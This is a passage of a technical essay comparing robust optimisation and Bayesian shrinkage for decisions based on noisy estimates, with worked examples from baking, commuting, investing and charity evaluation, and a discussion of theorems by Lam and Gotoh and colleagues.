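Suppose a loaf costs the baker 1 dollar and sells for 3, and unsold loaves are worthless. On four recorded days, customers wanted 20, 20, 40 and 40 loaves. An order of 20 earns 40 dollars every day. An order of 40 earns 80 dollars on busy days and 20 on quiet ones, an average of 50 with a standard deviation of 30, so she orders 40 under the plug-in rule. The standard error of that average is 30/√4 = 15. With $k=1$, the worst weights put a probability of 3/4 on quiet days, which lowers the average for an order of 40 to 35 dollars, so she orders 20. If sixteen days had shown the same even split, the standard error would be 7.5 and the worst case 42.5 dollars, so she would order 40. Orders in between are never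 better than both, because the worst-case payoff changes in a straight line from one to the other. The cautious order of 20 earns more on average if fewer than a third of all days are busy.

The formula is exact only while the worst weights stay non-negative, and when it fails, the worst case is the more sensible guide. Suppose someone offers her a free lottery ticket every day, and over 100 recorded days the ticket paid 100 dollars once and nothing otherwise. The average is 1 dollar and the standard error is about 1 dollar, so subtracting two standard errors gives −1 dollar, and she would turn down a free ticket. But no set of probabilities can give the ticket a negative expected value. The worst weights put zero on the winning day, so the worst-case value is zero.

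Duchi and Namkoong show that for bounded payoffs the gap between the formula and the true worst case is at most proportional to $1/n$, whereas the standard-deviation penalty shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$. They also give a computational reason to prefer the worst case. Subtracting a standard deviation directly can create several local peaks even in a well-behaved problem, so a solver may stop at the wrong one, whereas taking the worst case adds no such peaks.

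Other smooth divergences lead to nearly the same penalty. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for bounded payoffs, the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation when the radius is small. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) interprets the penalty as a correction for the optimistic bias of SAA.

### Moving the observed outcomes

Reweighting cannot produce an outcome missing from the data. If demand can take any value in a continuous range, a set made only of reweighted days never contains the true distribution, however large its radius. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) therefore builds the set from distributions made by moving the observed outcomes a limited distance. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work means the amount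 of probability moved times the distance moved. If the baker shifts both quiet days from 20 loaves to 16, she moves half the probability by 4 loaves, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 2.

Moving outcomes by a total distance of $r$ can lower a decision's average payoff by at most $r$ times the steepest slope of its payoff with respect to the data. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case reaches this limit if the payoff is concave (a straight line or a curve that bends downwards) and the outcomes can take any value.

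For the baker, this changes only the forecast. Whatever she ordered, she loses 3 dollars for each customer short of the number of loaves, so orders of 20 and 40 have the same steepest slope. At any radius $r$ up to 10, the worst case lowers the value of both orders by $3r$, and she orders 40, as she would under the plug-in rule. With the reweighted set and the same four days, she ordered 20.

The investor's payoff changes by $x$ per unit change in the return, so its slope is her stake. Her penalty is therefore $r|x|$, and if $r$ equals one standard error, she solves the same problem as with the interval. With several assets, the penalty is $r$ times a measure of the overall size of her holdings. Statisticians add similar penalties on the size of regression coefficients, usually to prevent overfitting.

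The Wasserstein distance can also use the squares of the distances that probability mass moves, so that long moves count more. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) shows that for smooth payoffs the penalty is then close to the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the payoff over the observed data. A decision whose payoff is steep only in a region with little data gets a smaller penalty under this version.

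### Distributions that pass a test

In both constructions, the baker must choose a radius. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, take this radius from a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data could plausibly have come from a given distribution. Their set contains every distribution that passes the test.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes each level of demand and compares the share of days at or below it with the share that a candidate distribution predicts. With 100 days and a 5% significance level, a candidate passes if the two shares never differ by more than about 13 percentage points. With 400 days, the limit is about 7. The true distribution fails such a test at most 5% of the time, so the set of distributions that pass contains it at least 95% of the time.

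Some earlier methods built the set from only the mean and variance of the data, which are not enough to find the best decision, even with unlimited data. Demand that is equally likely to be 20 or 40 has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and so does demand that is 25 on four days out of five and 50 on the fifth. The baker should order 40 loaves in the first case and 25 in the second. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, with a suitable test and under mild conditions on the problem, their robust choice, like SAA's, converges to the best decision as data accumulate.

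### A floor under the payoff

If the set contains the true distribution, the true average payoff of any decision is at least its worst average over the set. So if the set contains the true distribution with 95% probability, then with at least 95% probability the robust decision's true average payoff is no lower than the worst-case value that the decision-maker maximised. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this a finite-sample guarantee, because it holds for a given number of observations and not only in the limit.

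The guarantee protects a decision-maker against an inflated forecast, but not against choosing an option that earns less than another would have. The same argument gives the plug-in decision a floor, and although that floor can't be higher than the robust decision's, the plug-in decision may still earn more. With ten noisy options, one of which is worth 3, a decision-maker who subtracts two standard errors always has a floor of at least 1, because the certain option guarantees her that much. But she earns 2.0 on average, compared with 2.7 under the plug-in rule.

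Someone who wants a guarantee without a robust rule can split the data, choose by SAA on one half and estimate the payoff of that choice on the other. Bertsimas and colleagues object that this leaves only half the data for making the choice, when SAA decisions are already unstable in small samples. The usual confidence bound for the second half also assumes that the average payoff is roughly normally distributed, which in some of their examples is true only for impractically large samples.

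### How fast the radius should shrink

Estimation noise in an average falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so the penalty that worst-case optimisation adds should fall at the same rate. According to Kuhn and colleagues, a penalty that shrinks faster becomes negligible next to the noise, and the robust rule behaves like SAA, while one that shrinks more slowly dominates the noise it was meant to offset. For the reweighted set, the penalty grows with the square root of the divergence, so the right rate requires a divergence of at most $\rho/n$ with $\rho$ fixed.

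Wasserstein sets seemed to need a much larger radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose theirs so that the set would contain the true distribution, but the distance between the data and the true distribution shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ observations of $d$ numbers each, when $d$ is more than 2. Halving the radius then takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for an investor with ten assets. They warn that this radius is too conservative in practice and recommend choosing the radius by testing decisions on held-out or resampled data.

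Gao showed that a smaller set is enough to give the floor. Under suitable conditions on the data and the payoffs, a radius of about $1/\sqrt n$ gives a floor for all decisions at once, up to an error of about $1/n$. The set can leave out the true distribution as long as, for each decision, it contains a distribution under which that decision does about as badly as it really will. For instance, if an investor cares only about average returns, the set needs to allow for averages as low as the true ones, and the rest of the distribution's shape doesn't matter.

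The rate doesn't determine the multiple of the standard error, which depends on how many options the floor has to cover. With two standard errors, the bound for one option holds 97.7% of the time, but the bounds for ten independent options all hold at once only 79% of the time. Covering all ten with 95% probability takes about 2.6 standard errors. That radius is sensible for someone who needs a reliable guarantee, but it can be far too large for maximising average payoff, as it would be for a decision-maker who thinks there is an even chance that one of her ten options is worth 3. Gotoh and colleagues likewise found in earlier work that radii based on the usual 90% or 95% confidence levels can be very conservative.

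### When the observations are noisy too

So far the baker's records have been accurate, and the only noise has come from having too few of them. Suppose now that demand is exactly 30 loaves every day, but her assistant's count is always 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. Collecting more records will not help, because they converge to an even split between 20 and 40, which is a Wasserstein distance of 10 from the true distribution. If she treats the records as accurate, she orders 40 loaves and earns 50 dollars a day, when an order of 30 would earn 60.

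She could keep the radius at 10 or more however much data she has, but the set would then include many distributions that are very different from the true one. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, develop an alternative for when the decision-maker knows the distribution of the measurement error. They draw a Wasserstein ball around the noisy records. A candidate distribution of true demand enters the uncertainty set only if adding the measurement error to it gives a distribution inside the ball. Constant demand of 30 qualifies, since adding or subtracting 10 produces exactly the even split between 20 and 40. The radius can now shrink as records accumulate, and the baker's order approaches 30.

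Hsieh and Gan also prove that, under mild conditions, the worst-case value is at least as high with this set as with a ball of the same radius that treats the records as clean. Error with an average of zero spreads the outcomes out, which cannot raise the average of a concave payoff. Each candidate therefore does at least as well as its blurred version, which lies in the ball. The "blessing" in their title is this increase in the value that the decision-maker can promise, which doesn't necessarily increase what she earns. The method suits data to which a statistical agency has added random noise from a published distribution to protect privacy. A baker who doesn't know the distribution of her assistant's counting errors would have to estimate it as well.

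## Robust rules compared with Bayesian shrinkage

A Bayesian statistician would object that a decision-maker can allow for noise without planning for the worst case. On this view, the plug-in rule fails because it treats a single number as the truth. The decision-maker should instead give each possible value a probability and pick the option with the highest average payoff. For example, if the manager of Delage's drug company thought the yield was as likely to be 2% above the estimate as 2% below it, she would pick the robust plan because it earns more on average.

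### Averaging over what may be true

Such a decision-maker starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what she expects before she sees any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior. Suppose an option's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and its estimate $\hat v$ has normal noise with standard error $s$. The posterior mean is

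$$\tilde v = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\hat v-\mu).$$

This is shrinkage. It pulls the estimate towards $\mu$, and it pulls harder when the estimate is noisier.

Suppose the commuter learns that services in towns like hers save 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The fraction is 9/(9+25) = 0.26 for the bus, so her estimate falls from 14 to 11.1. For the train it is 9/(9+4) = 0.69, and her estimate falls only from 12 to 11.4. She buys the train pass. If the average service saved 13 minutes, shrinkage would raise the train's figure to 12.3 and lower the bus's to 13.3, and she would buy the bus pass. She would choose the bus whenever the average was above about 10.8 minutes.

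Choosing by posterior mean removes the expected disappointment, provided the prior is right. Let $c$ be the option with the highest posterior mean. Once the estimates are in, $c$ is settled, and $\tilde v_c$ is by definition the average true value of $c$ over all the situations that could have produced those estimates:

$$E[\,\tilde v_c - v_c \mid \text{estimates}\,]=0.$$

Since this holds for every set of estimates, it also holds on average across them. Unbiasedness is different because it means that an estimate averages to the truth when the truth stays fixed and the estimates vary, whereas the decision-maker has the estimates and doesn't know the truth. No other option has a posterior mean above $\tilde v_c$, so no rule that uses the same data can earn more on average.

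In a variant of the earlier example, one option is certain to be worth 1, and ten others are measured with a standard error of 1 and have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the plug-in rule, the decision-maker expects 2.19 on average and gets 1.13. If she knows the distribution and chooses by posterior mean, she both expects and gets 1.21 on average. Using the posterior mean therefore raises the value she gets by only 0.08, but it removes an average overestimate of 1.06 from her forecast.

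The guarantee holds on average over the situations that the prior describes, but it can fail in any particular one. When three options are all worth exactly 0, shrinking with the same prior halves the winner's average estimate from 0.85 to 0.42, which is still too high.

### When a prior amounts to a safety margin

A prior with mean 0 and variance 1 halves each of the ten noisy estimates, so a noisy option beats the certain one only if its estimate exceeds 2. Subtracting one standard error gives the same threshold. Reducing the prior variance to 0.5 cuts each estimate to a third of its original value and raises the threshold to 3, the same as under the two-standard-error rule.

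The match depends on the numbers in the example. If the certain option is worth $a$, the posterior mean of a noisy option exceeds $a$ when its estimate exceeds

$$a + (a-\mu)\,\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The lower-confidence-bound rule requires an estimate above $a+ks$. With the prior variance still 1 and the matching $k=1$, raising the value of the certain option from 1 to 3 raises the Bayesian threshold to 6 but the robust threshold only to 4. If the certain option is worth nothing, the Bayesian rule accepts any positive estimate, but the robust rule still requires one above 1.

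The Bayesian margin also shrinks faster than the robust margin as the amount of data grows. Four times as much data halves the standard error, which reduces the robust margin by half and the Bayesian margin by three quarters.

The Bayesian margin can be negative when the average noisy option is better than the certain one. In Rasmusen's case, for example, the manager should accept some policies that look worse than the current one. Ranking options by a lower bound can't produce this result, because the bound is never above a noisy option's estimate.

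### Shrinkage without a prior belief

All this assumes that the decision-maker knows $\mu$ and $\tau$. If she has several estimates, she can use them to work out how much to shrink them. James and Stein published the best-known method in 1961, and *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains it and tests it on data.

Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be independent estimates, each divided by its standard error, and let $t_1,\dots,t_N$ be the true values in the same units. Take any guess at the true values, here zero for all of them, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared estimates. The James–Stein rule replaces each $x_i$ with

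$$\left(1-\frac{N-2}{S}\right)x_i.$$

The raw estimates have an average total squared error of $N$. With three or more estimates, the James–Stein error is smaller whatever the true values are. It is at most

$$N-\frac{(N-2)^2}{N-2+\sum t_i^2},$$

which equals 2 if the guess is exactly right. If the true values varied around zero with variance $\tau^2$, the estimates would have variance $1+\tau^2$, and the right proportion to remove would be $1/(1+\tau^2)$. The quantity $(N-2)/S$ averages exactly that. If the true values are far from the guess, $S$ is large and the estimates hardly move. The theorem itself doesn't assume that the true values come from any distribution, so a person who rejects priors altogether has to accept it.

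Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. They shrank each average towards the players' overall average, keeping only 21% of its deviation (on a transformed scale). This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

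One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included as a known star. He began the season at .400, the method predicted .290, and he finished at .346. The guarantee covers only the total error. For a single unusual player among 18, the average squared error can be 4.6 times that of the raw estimate, a serious drawback when deciding whether to hire that player. The method also cannot change which player looks best, because all 18 had the same number of attempts.

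Shrinkage can change the order when some estimates are noisier than others. Efron and Morris also studied toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw figure had 29% more cases than its age profile predicted, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced the excess to 3.5%, and the city dropped from first place to twelfth. The excess in the second-ranked city fell only from 21% to 19%, because its standard error was 4 points.

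The robust rule would also demote the first city, but its ranking differs from shrinkage's at the bottom of the list. One city there was 67% below prediction with a standard error of 22 points, and another was 30% below with a standard error of 6. A health agency using the raw figures to choose which of the two needed treatment more would pick the one 30% below, and subtracting a standard error from each figure widens the gap. Shrinkage changes the estimates to 14% and 23% below respectively, which reverses the order, because most of the 67% shortfall is probably noise.

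Efron and Morris estimated the variance of the cities' true rates at 0.012 but considered anything from 0.004 to 0.037 likely. Across that range, the shrinkage formula gives the noisy city an excess of 1% to 8% and its rival 16% to 21%, so this uncertainty about the prior doesn't change which city ranks first.

Statisticians call a model hierarchical when it learns the prior from the options in this way. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that his 2007 paper and Smith and Winkler's both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, although his dealt with a series of two-way choices and theirs with a single choice from a list. Such models need a reasonably long list of comparable options, so they can't help much with just two estimates, one for the bus and one for the train, or with one asset.

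### Whether robust portfolios are shrinkage in another form

The investor with a single asset can still multiply her plug-in stake by a fixed fraction $b$. Her average payoff with $T$ years of data is then

$$\frac{2bt^2-b^2(t^2+1)}{2T},$$

where $t$ is the true mean in standard errors. The best fraction is $t^2/(t^2+1)$. For ten years of data, it is 0.385 and earns about 1.2% a year, compared with 0.5% for the robust rule and −1.9% for the plug-in rule.

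But she needs the true mean to compute that fraction, and the true mean is what she is trying to estimate. A rough guess is often enough. If she guesses 2.5% when the true mean is 5%, she uses a fraction of 0.14 and earns 0.7%, still more than the robust investor. If she guesses 10%, she uses 0.71 and earns 0.3%, less than the robust investor but much better than the plug-in result.

Scherer (2007), in *Can robust portfolio optimisation help to build better portfolios?*, challenged robust methods on these grounds. According to the textbook chapter *Robust Portfolio Optimisation and Estimation Error*, robust optimisation is equivalent to Bayesian shrinkage and offers "no marginal value" beyond it. According to the chapter, the implied shrinkage is also hard to control, and investors have no guidance on how averse to uncertainty they should be.

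For an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, the first part of the claim is almost exactly right. Suppose an investor has $N$ independent assets with known variances and no limits on her holdings. Her penalty is $\kappa$ times the standard error of the portfolio's estimated return. Since that standard error is proportional to the portfolio's risk, portfolios with equal risk have equal penalties, and among them she wants the one with the highest estimated return. This makes her stakes proportional to the plug-in stakes. If she multiplies the plug-in stakes by $b$, her worst-case payoff is

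$$\frac{1}{T}\left(bS-\kappa b\sqrt S-\frac{b^2S}{2}\right),$$

with $S$ defined as before. The best multiplier is $1-\kappa/\sqrt S$, or zero if that is negative. James–Stein multiplies the same stakes by $1-(N-2)/S$.

The two multipliers behave differently as the evidence gets stronger. With eleven assets, $S$ averages 11 if all the true means are zero. At that value, if $\kappa=2.71$, both rules keep 18% of the plug-in stakes. When $S$ is 100, a sign of real differences in returns, James–Stein keeps 91% and the robust rule 73%.

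The equivalence fails when each asset has its own interval, because the investor then takes no position in any asset whose estimated mean is within one standard error of zero. With normal noise, a posterior mean always rises with the estimate unless the prior puts all its weight on one value, so it can't stay at zero over only a limited range. No prior therefore gives this rule as its posterior mean. The rule does pick the posterior's most probable value under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, but that prior's width has to be proportional to the standard error, so the investor's beliefs before seeing any data would depend on how much data she was about to see.

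So the interval rule is not the best possible rule for any prior, but it can still beat a particular form of shrinkage. The table gives the average yearly payoff from eleven assets with fifty years of data, using the James–Stein formula to shrink estimates toward zero.

| True means | Plug-in | Separate intervals | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset at 1.77 standard errors, ten at zero | −7.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% |
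| All eleven at one standard error | 0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

James–Stein shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so when ten assets are worthless and one is good, it also cuts the stake in the good one. The interval rule removes most of the worthless assets and keeps more of the stake in the good one. A Bayesian who expected most assets to be worthless would use a prior that did the same, and would do better than the interval rule if the prior was accurate. The claim that robust rules have "no marginal value" is therefore fair for someone who has the right prior, but too harsh for someone choosing between two ready-made formulas.

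### Karnofsky's argument about charities

For charities, the prior is often the main point of dispute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that donors should not rank charities by rough estimates of good done per dollar. He compared two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handles such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews at the average of 3.66 stars to each beer's record. The same formula would give the restaurants about 4.0 and 4.7 stars.

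Karnofsky then considered a claim so rough that its standard error is as large as the claim itself. If the donor's prior for the value of an action is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is $X$, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}.$$

A claimed value of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so beyond a certain point a larger claim is a weaker reason to give.

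That conclusion depends on the prior's shape. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates, but objected that a normal or log-normal prior is wrong for extreme cases. A normal prior all but rules out a value of 100. Suppose instead that one action in a thousand is worth $X$ and the rest are worth nothing. An estimate of $X$ with a standard error of $X$ then raises the probability of the high value from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If $X$ is 100, the action's expected value is about 0.16, sixteen times as much as under Karnofsky's prior. If $X$ is 1,000, the expected value is ten times higher again. Rough estimates still deserve scepticism under this prior, but bigger claims are no longer worth less.

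Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the spread in cost-effectiveness among charities matters. He assumed that an estimate of 100 dollars per life saved came from the most cost-effective 5% of charities. The typical charity then saves a life for about 4,500 dollars if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, and for about 260 dollars if they differ by up to a factor of ten.

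Karnofsky doubted that donors could write down a suitable prior and preferred to state his intuition openly. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, replies that the adjustment then isn't Bayesian, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation. Luke Muehlhauser had called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The former analyst accepts that solution for organisations with long records of estimates and measured results, but says that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution" and that most charitable programmes have no such records.

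An investor cannot avoid the problem of choosing a prior by using an uninformative one. If she knows her variances, a completely flat prior gives back the plug-in rule, because the shrinkage goes to zero as $\tau$ grows. Kan and Zhou show that when she must estimate the variances too, a Bayesian with an uninformative prior always does better on average than the plug-in investor. They also construct a rule that always does better than this Bayesian.

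GiveWell later had to choose between shrinkage and a lower bound. Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for criticism, proposed ranking programmes by the 20th percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness, which for normal errors means subtracting 0.84 standard errors. GiveWell declined in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), arguing that it already shrinks the inputs and that subtracting a margin as well would correct for the same noise twice. For example, one trial found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. The margin would also be large. GiveWell's best estimate for a mosquito-net campaign in Uganda was 18 times the value of giving cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 times, so Haber's rule would score it at 7 or less.

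The objection to double correction is sound, but it doesn't show that GiveWell's adjustments are the right size. GiveWell concedes that it will probably never know which method is closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true effects. The choice of method may affect its grants. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* sketches an explicit Bayesian adjustment in which a low prior changes the ranking of New Incentives, one of GiveWell's top charities.

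### A set of priors instead of one

Defenders of robust rules can argue that informed people who disagree about the prior may find it easier to agree on a range for the true inputs. Wald's worst-case criterion needs no probabilities for those inputs. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise, maxmin expected utility, in which a decision-maker holds a set of priors, calculates each option's average payoff under each prior, and chooses the option whose lowest average is highest. They showed that a person whose choices obey certain rules of consistency, including a preference for hedging against unknown odds, will choose as if she were using this method.

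Karnofsky held a similar view. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, he called it unsatisfactory to adjust a probability for one's doubts and then just maximise expected value. He thought that when two actions have the same estimated probability of success, people should hesitate more over the one supported by reasoning they trust less. A Bayesian with a single prior treats the two actions alike if their payoffs are the same.

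A worst-case decision is often also the best decision for some particular prior, so the robust and Bayesian approaches are closer than they seem. When the baker with four recorded days guarded against reweighting with $k=1$, she ordered 20 loaves. A baker who believed that a quarter of days were busy would also order 20. Bayesians object that the belief implied by the robust rule depends on the decision being made. The robust baker would evaluate a contract that lost money on busy days as if three quarters of days were busy, so she would be acting on two incompatible beliefs about the same customers at the same time.

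Ben-Haim, whose info-gap theory is another robust approach, asks where the Bayesian's probability distributions are supposed to come from. In info-gap theory, the decision-maker states the lowest payoff she can accept and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. For an option with estimate $\hat v_i$, standard error $s_i$ and required payoff $q$, this robustness is

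$$\frac{\hat v_i-q}{s_i}.$$

If the commuter needs to save 10 minutes, the bus scores (14 − 10)/5 = 0.8 and the train scores (12 − 10)/2 = 1, so she buys the train pass. If she needs to save 11, the bus scores 0.6 and the train 0.5, so she buys the bus pass.

Ben-Haim proves that under some conditions the most robust option is also the most likely to meet the requirement, even if the decision-maker doesn't know the exact shape of the distribution. One condition is that the true value is distributed around the estimate, with a spread proportional to the stated error. This condition fails when the estimates need shrinking, because the true values are then not centred on them. With the commuter's prior, which has a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, the train has a 59% chance of saving at least 11 minutes and the bus has a 51% chance, although the bus is more robust under info-gap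 theory.

Robust rules also depend on arbitrary inputs. Most centre the set on the raw estimate, which amounts to assuming that the bus is as likely to save more than 14 minutes as less. The size of the set is just as open to dispute, and because the worst case usually lies on the boundary, the most pessimistic member often determines the decision. Suppose the decision-maker with ten noisy options admits every prior with mean 0 and a variance between 0.5 and 1. Maxmin expected utility then requires an estimate above 3. If she lowers the minimum variance to 0.1 for safety, the threshold rises to 11.

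The commuter can at least check her prior by asking commuters in other towns how much time they save on average, whereas she could not use any data on other services to decide what radius or requirement to adopt.

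## Theorems on when robust rules win, tie and lose

In smooth problems with plenty of data, the uncertainty-set radius that gives the highest average payoff is provably close to zero. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that caution cannot improve on SAA's regret to leading order, so any reduction in regret becomes negligible relative to the regret itself as observations accumulate.

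### An extra loss and an extra spread

Lam's theorem covers any method that has an adjustable setting $\lambda$, such as the radius of an uncertainty set or the weight on a penalty, and that reduces to SAA when $\lambda$ is zero. The setting can depend on the number of observations $n$ in any way, as long as it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Suppose the decision is a single number, such as a stake, and write $x^*$ for the best one. The theorem assumes that the method's decision is close to

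$$x^* + \frac{Y}{\sqrt n} + \lambda K,$$

where $Y$ is normal noise with an average of zero, and $K$ is the distance the decision moves per unit of $\lambda$. Near its peak, a smooth payoff falls with the square of the distance from the peak. If $c$ measures how sharply it curves there, the regret is about

$$\frac c2\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda K\right)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{cY^2}{2n}}_{\text{SAA's regret}} + \underbrace{\frac{c\lambda^2K^2}{2}}_{\text{extra loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{c\lambda KY}{\sqrt n}}_{\text{extra spread}}.$$

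The extra loss comes from moving the decision away from the best one, and it is never negative. The extra spread makes the regret more variable without changing its average. It averages zero because an error of a given size is as likely to be positive as negative.

Both effects appear for the investor who guards against an error of one standard error, if the true mean is many standard errors above zero. The unit here is the regret of a plug-in investor whose estimate is off by one standard error in either direction. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the robust investor's cut corrects it exactly, and her regret is 0. If it is one standard error too low, the cut leaves her two standard errors off, and her regret is 4. Her average regret over the two cases is 2, of which 1 comes from the noise and 1 from the cut. The extra spread puts her regret 2 above or 2 below that average.

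The outcome then depends on how fast $\lambda$ shrinks. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, both extra terms become negligible next to SAA's regret, and the two methods tie. If it shrinks more slowly, the extra loss comes to dominate, and the method does much worse than SAA. At a rate of exactly $1/\sqrt n$, the extra terms stay in proportion to SAA's regret, so the method has a higher average regret and a more variable one. This is also the rate that gives a reliable floor under the payoff, so a decision-maker who sizes her set to get that floor pays for it in average regret. (For a set based on a divergence, $\lambda$ corresponds to the square root of the divergence.)

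Lam states the result as an ordering of whole distributions. For any convex function $u$ that never decreases, such as the regret itself or its square, the average of $u$ applied to $n$ times the regret is, in the limit, no higher for SAA than for the other method. Lam calls SAA's regret "second-order stochastically dominated", which is favourable to SAA because regret is a loss. Economists usually apply the term to gains, where the dominant option is the better one.

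The theorem applies to penalties on the size of the decision, to DRO with smooth divergences, and to common forms of Wasserstein DRO. It also applies to a Bayesian who fits a parametric model and maximises her average payoff over the posterior. Without an added penalty, she ties with the plug-in rule to leading order, because her prior's adjustment to an estimate shrinks faster than the noise. A good prior can therefore help a lot with ten years of data but very little with a thousand.

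### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem describes a limit as the amount of data grows, and it can take a lot of data to get close to that limit. The plug-in investor, for example, needed 26 years of data to do as well as the robust one.

Smoothness can also fail, for example when an asset's true average return equals the safe rate, so that the best stake is exactly zero. The robust investor's penalty has a kink at zero, so she often stakes nothing, and her average regret is only 15% of the plug-in investor's, however much data she collects. The lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, has a similar kink. Lam mentions it as suited to problems with a great many unknowns, most of which don't matter. The theorem doesn't cover such problems because it holds the number of decisions fixed while the data grow.

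The theorem also doesn't cover the commuter's choice, since there is no continuous range of options between a bus pass and a train pass. For some non-smooth payoffs, SAA's regret falls only as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$. Lam notes that a variance penalty of the kind Duchi and Namkoong studied can restore the faster rate in certain examples.

Lam lists two further exceptions. In some inventory problems, a method called operational statistics beats SAA at every sample size, whatever the true parameter. A decision-maker with many separate problems to solve at once can also pool their data and shrink the individual solutions towards a common one, much as James and Stein did with estimates.

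The theorem also does not cover the case where $K$ is zero, meaning that the penalty does not move the ideal decision. For example, an investor might penalise the square of her stake when the best stake is zero. The penalty then shrinks her stake towards the best one, and the extra loss disappears.

### A gain too small for the theorem to register

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. With the right weight on the penalty, it always has a lower average squared error than ordinary regression, even in large samples. This seems to contradict Lam's result, but Lam explains that the improvement is of order $1/n^2$, while the error is of order $1/n$.

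The investor who multiplies her plug-in stake by the best fixed fraction does the same thing as ridge regression. The next table compares her with the investor who guards against one standard error. As before, the true mean is 5% and the standard deviation is 20%. The last two columns give the change in average payoff relative to the plug-in rule, in percentage points a year.

| Years of data | Plug-in regret | Best fixed fraction | One-standard-error interval |
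|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| 100 | 0.5% | +0.07 | −0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | +0.0008 | −0.05 |

Between 100 and 1,000 years, the plug-in regret falls by a factor of 10 and the gain from the best fraction falls by a factor of almost 90. The investor who uses the interval loses an amount comparable to the plug-in regret, as the theorem predicts.

Lam adds that the extra spread, of order $1/n^{3/2}$ here, swamps so small a gain. That is true in any single sample; for example, with a hundred years of data, shrinking the stake gives a better result only about 43% of the time. But the spread averages out over repeated samples, leaving the gain, so someone who cares only about her average payoff should still shrink the stake if she knows by how much.

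### Caution or optimism

Gotoh and colleagues prove that, with finite data, some adjustment to SAA nearly always raises the average payoff, although the adjustment may have to be optimistic. This result appears to contradict Lam's.

In their method, a setting $\delta$ controls how far the weights on the observed days move from equality. A positive $\delta$ gives DRO, and zero gives SAA. A negative $\delta$ moves the weights to raise the payoff instead of lowering it, which the paper calls distributionally optimistic optimisation.

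The argument is simplest for a payoff that is quadratic in the decision, with curvature $c$. A small $\delta$ has two effects on the decision. It shifts the average decision by an amount $a\delta$, and it changes the variance of the decision across samples from $V/n$ to $(V+g\delta)/n$. The average regret is then about

$$\frac c2\left[a^2\delta^2+\frac{V+g\delta}{n}\right].$$

For a small $\delta$, the cost of the shift is tiny, since it depends on the square of $\delta$, while the change in variance is directly proportional to $\delta$. A small enough step in the right direction therefore always helps, unless $g$ is zero. If caution makes the decision steadier from one sample to the next, $g$ is negative, and a cautious rule beats SAA. If caution makes the decision more erratic, $g$ is positive, and an optimistic rule beats SAA. The best setting is

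$$\delta=-\frac{g}{2na^2},$$

and it saves $cg^2/(8a^2n^2)$, which is again of order $1/n^2$. For other payoffs, the curvature can change along with the variance, and the sign of a derivative that combines the two effects determines which direction helps.

The variance condition also explains the investor's results at long horizons. Multiplying every stake by a fraction below one helps because it reduces the variance of the stake. When the true mean is far from zero, guarding against an interval subtracts the same amount from every stake. This leaves the variance unchanged, so the robust rule does worse than the plug-in rule at every radius above zero.

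The two theorems are compatible because Lam's approximation leaves out the change in variance, which is too small to matter to leading order. Lam multiplies the regret by $n$ before taking the limit, so a gain of order $1/n^2$ still goes to zero. Gotoh and colleagues agree that the advantage over SAA is "at best modest" with a moderate amount of data and vanishes in the limit.

### An order that should have been bolder

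The paper's example of optimism winning is an inventory problem. A retailer buys units for 9 and sells them for 10, and unsold units are worthless. On 90% of days, demand exceeds 250 units, by 10 on average. On the other 10%, it falls short of 250, by 60 on average. She earns 1 on each unit sold and loses 9 on each unit left over, so she should order the amount that demand exceeds 90% of the time, which is 250.

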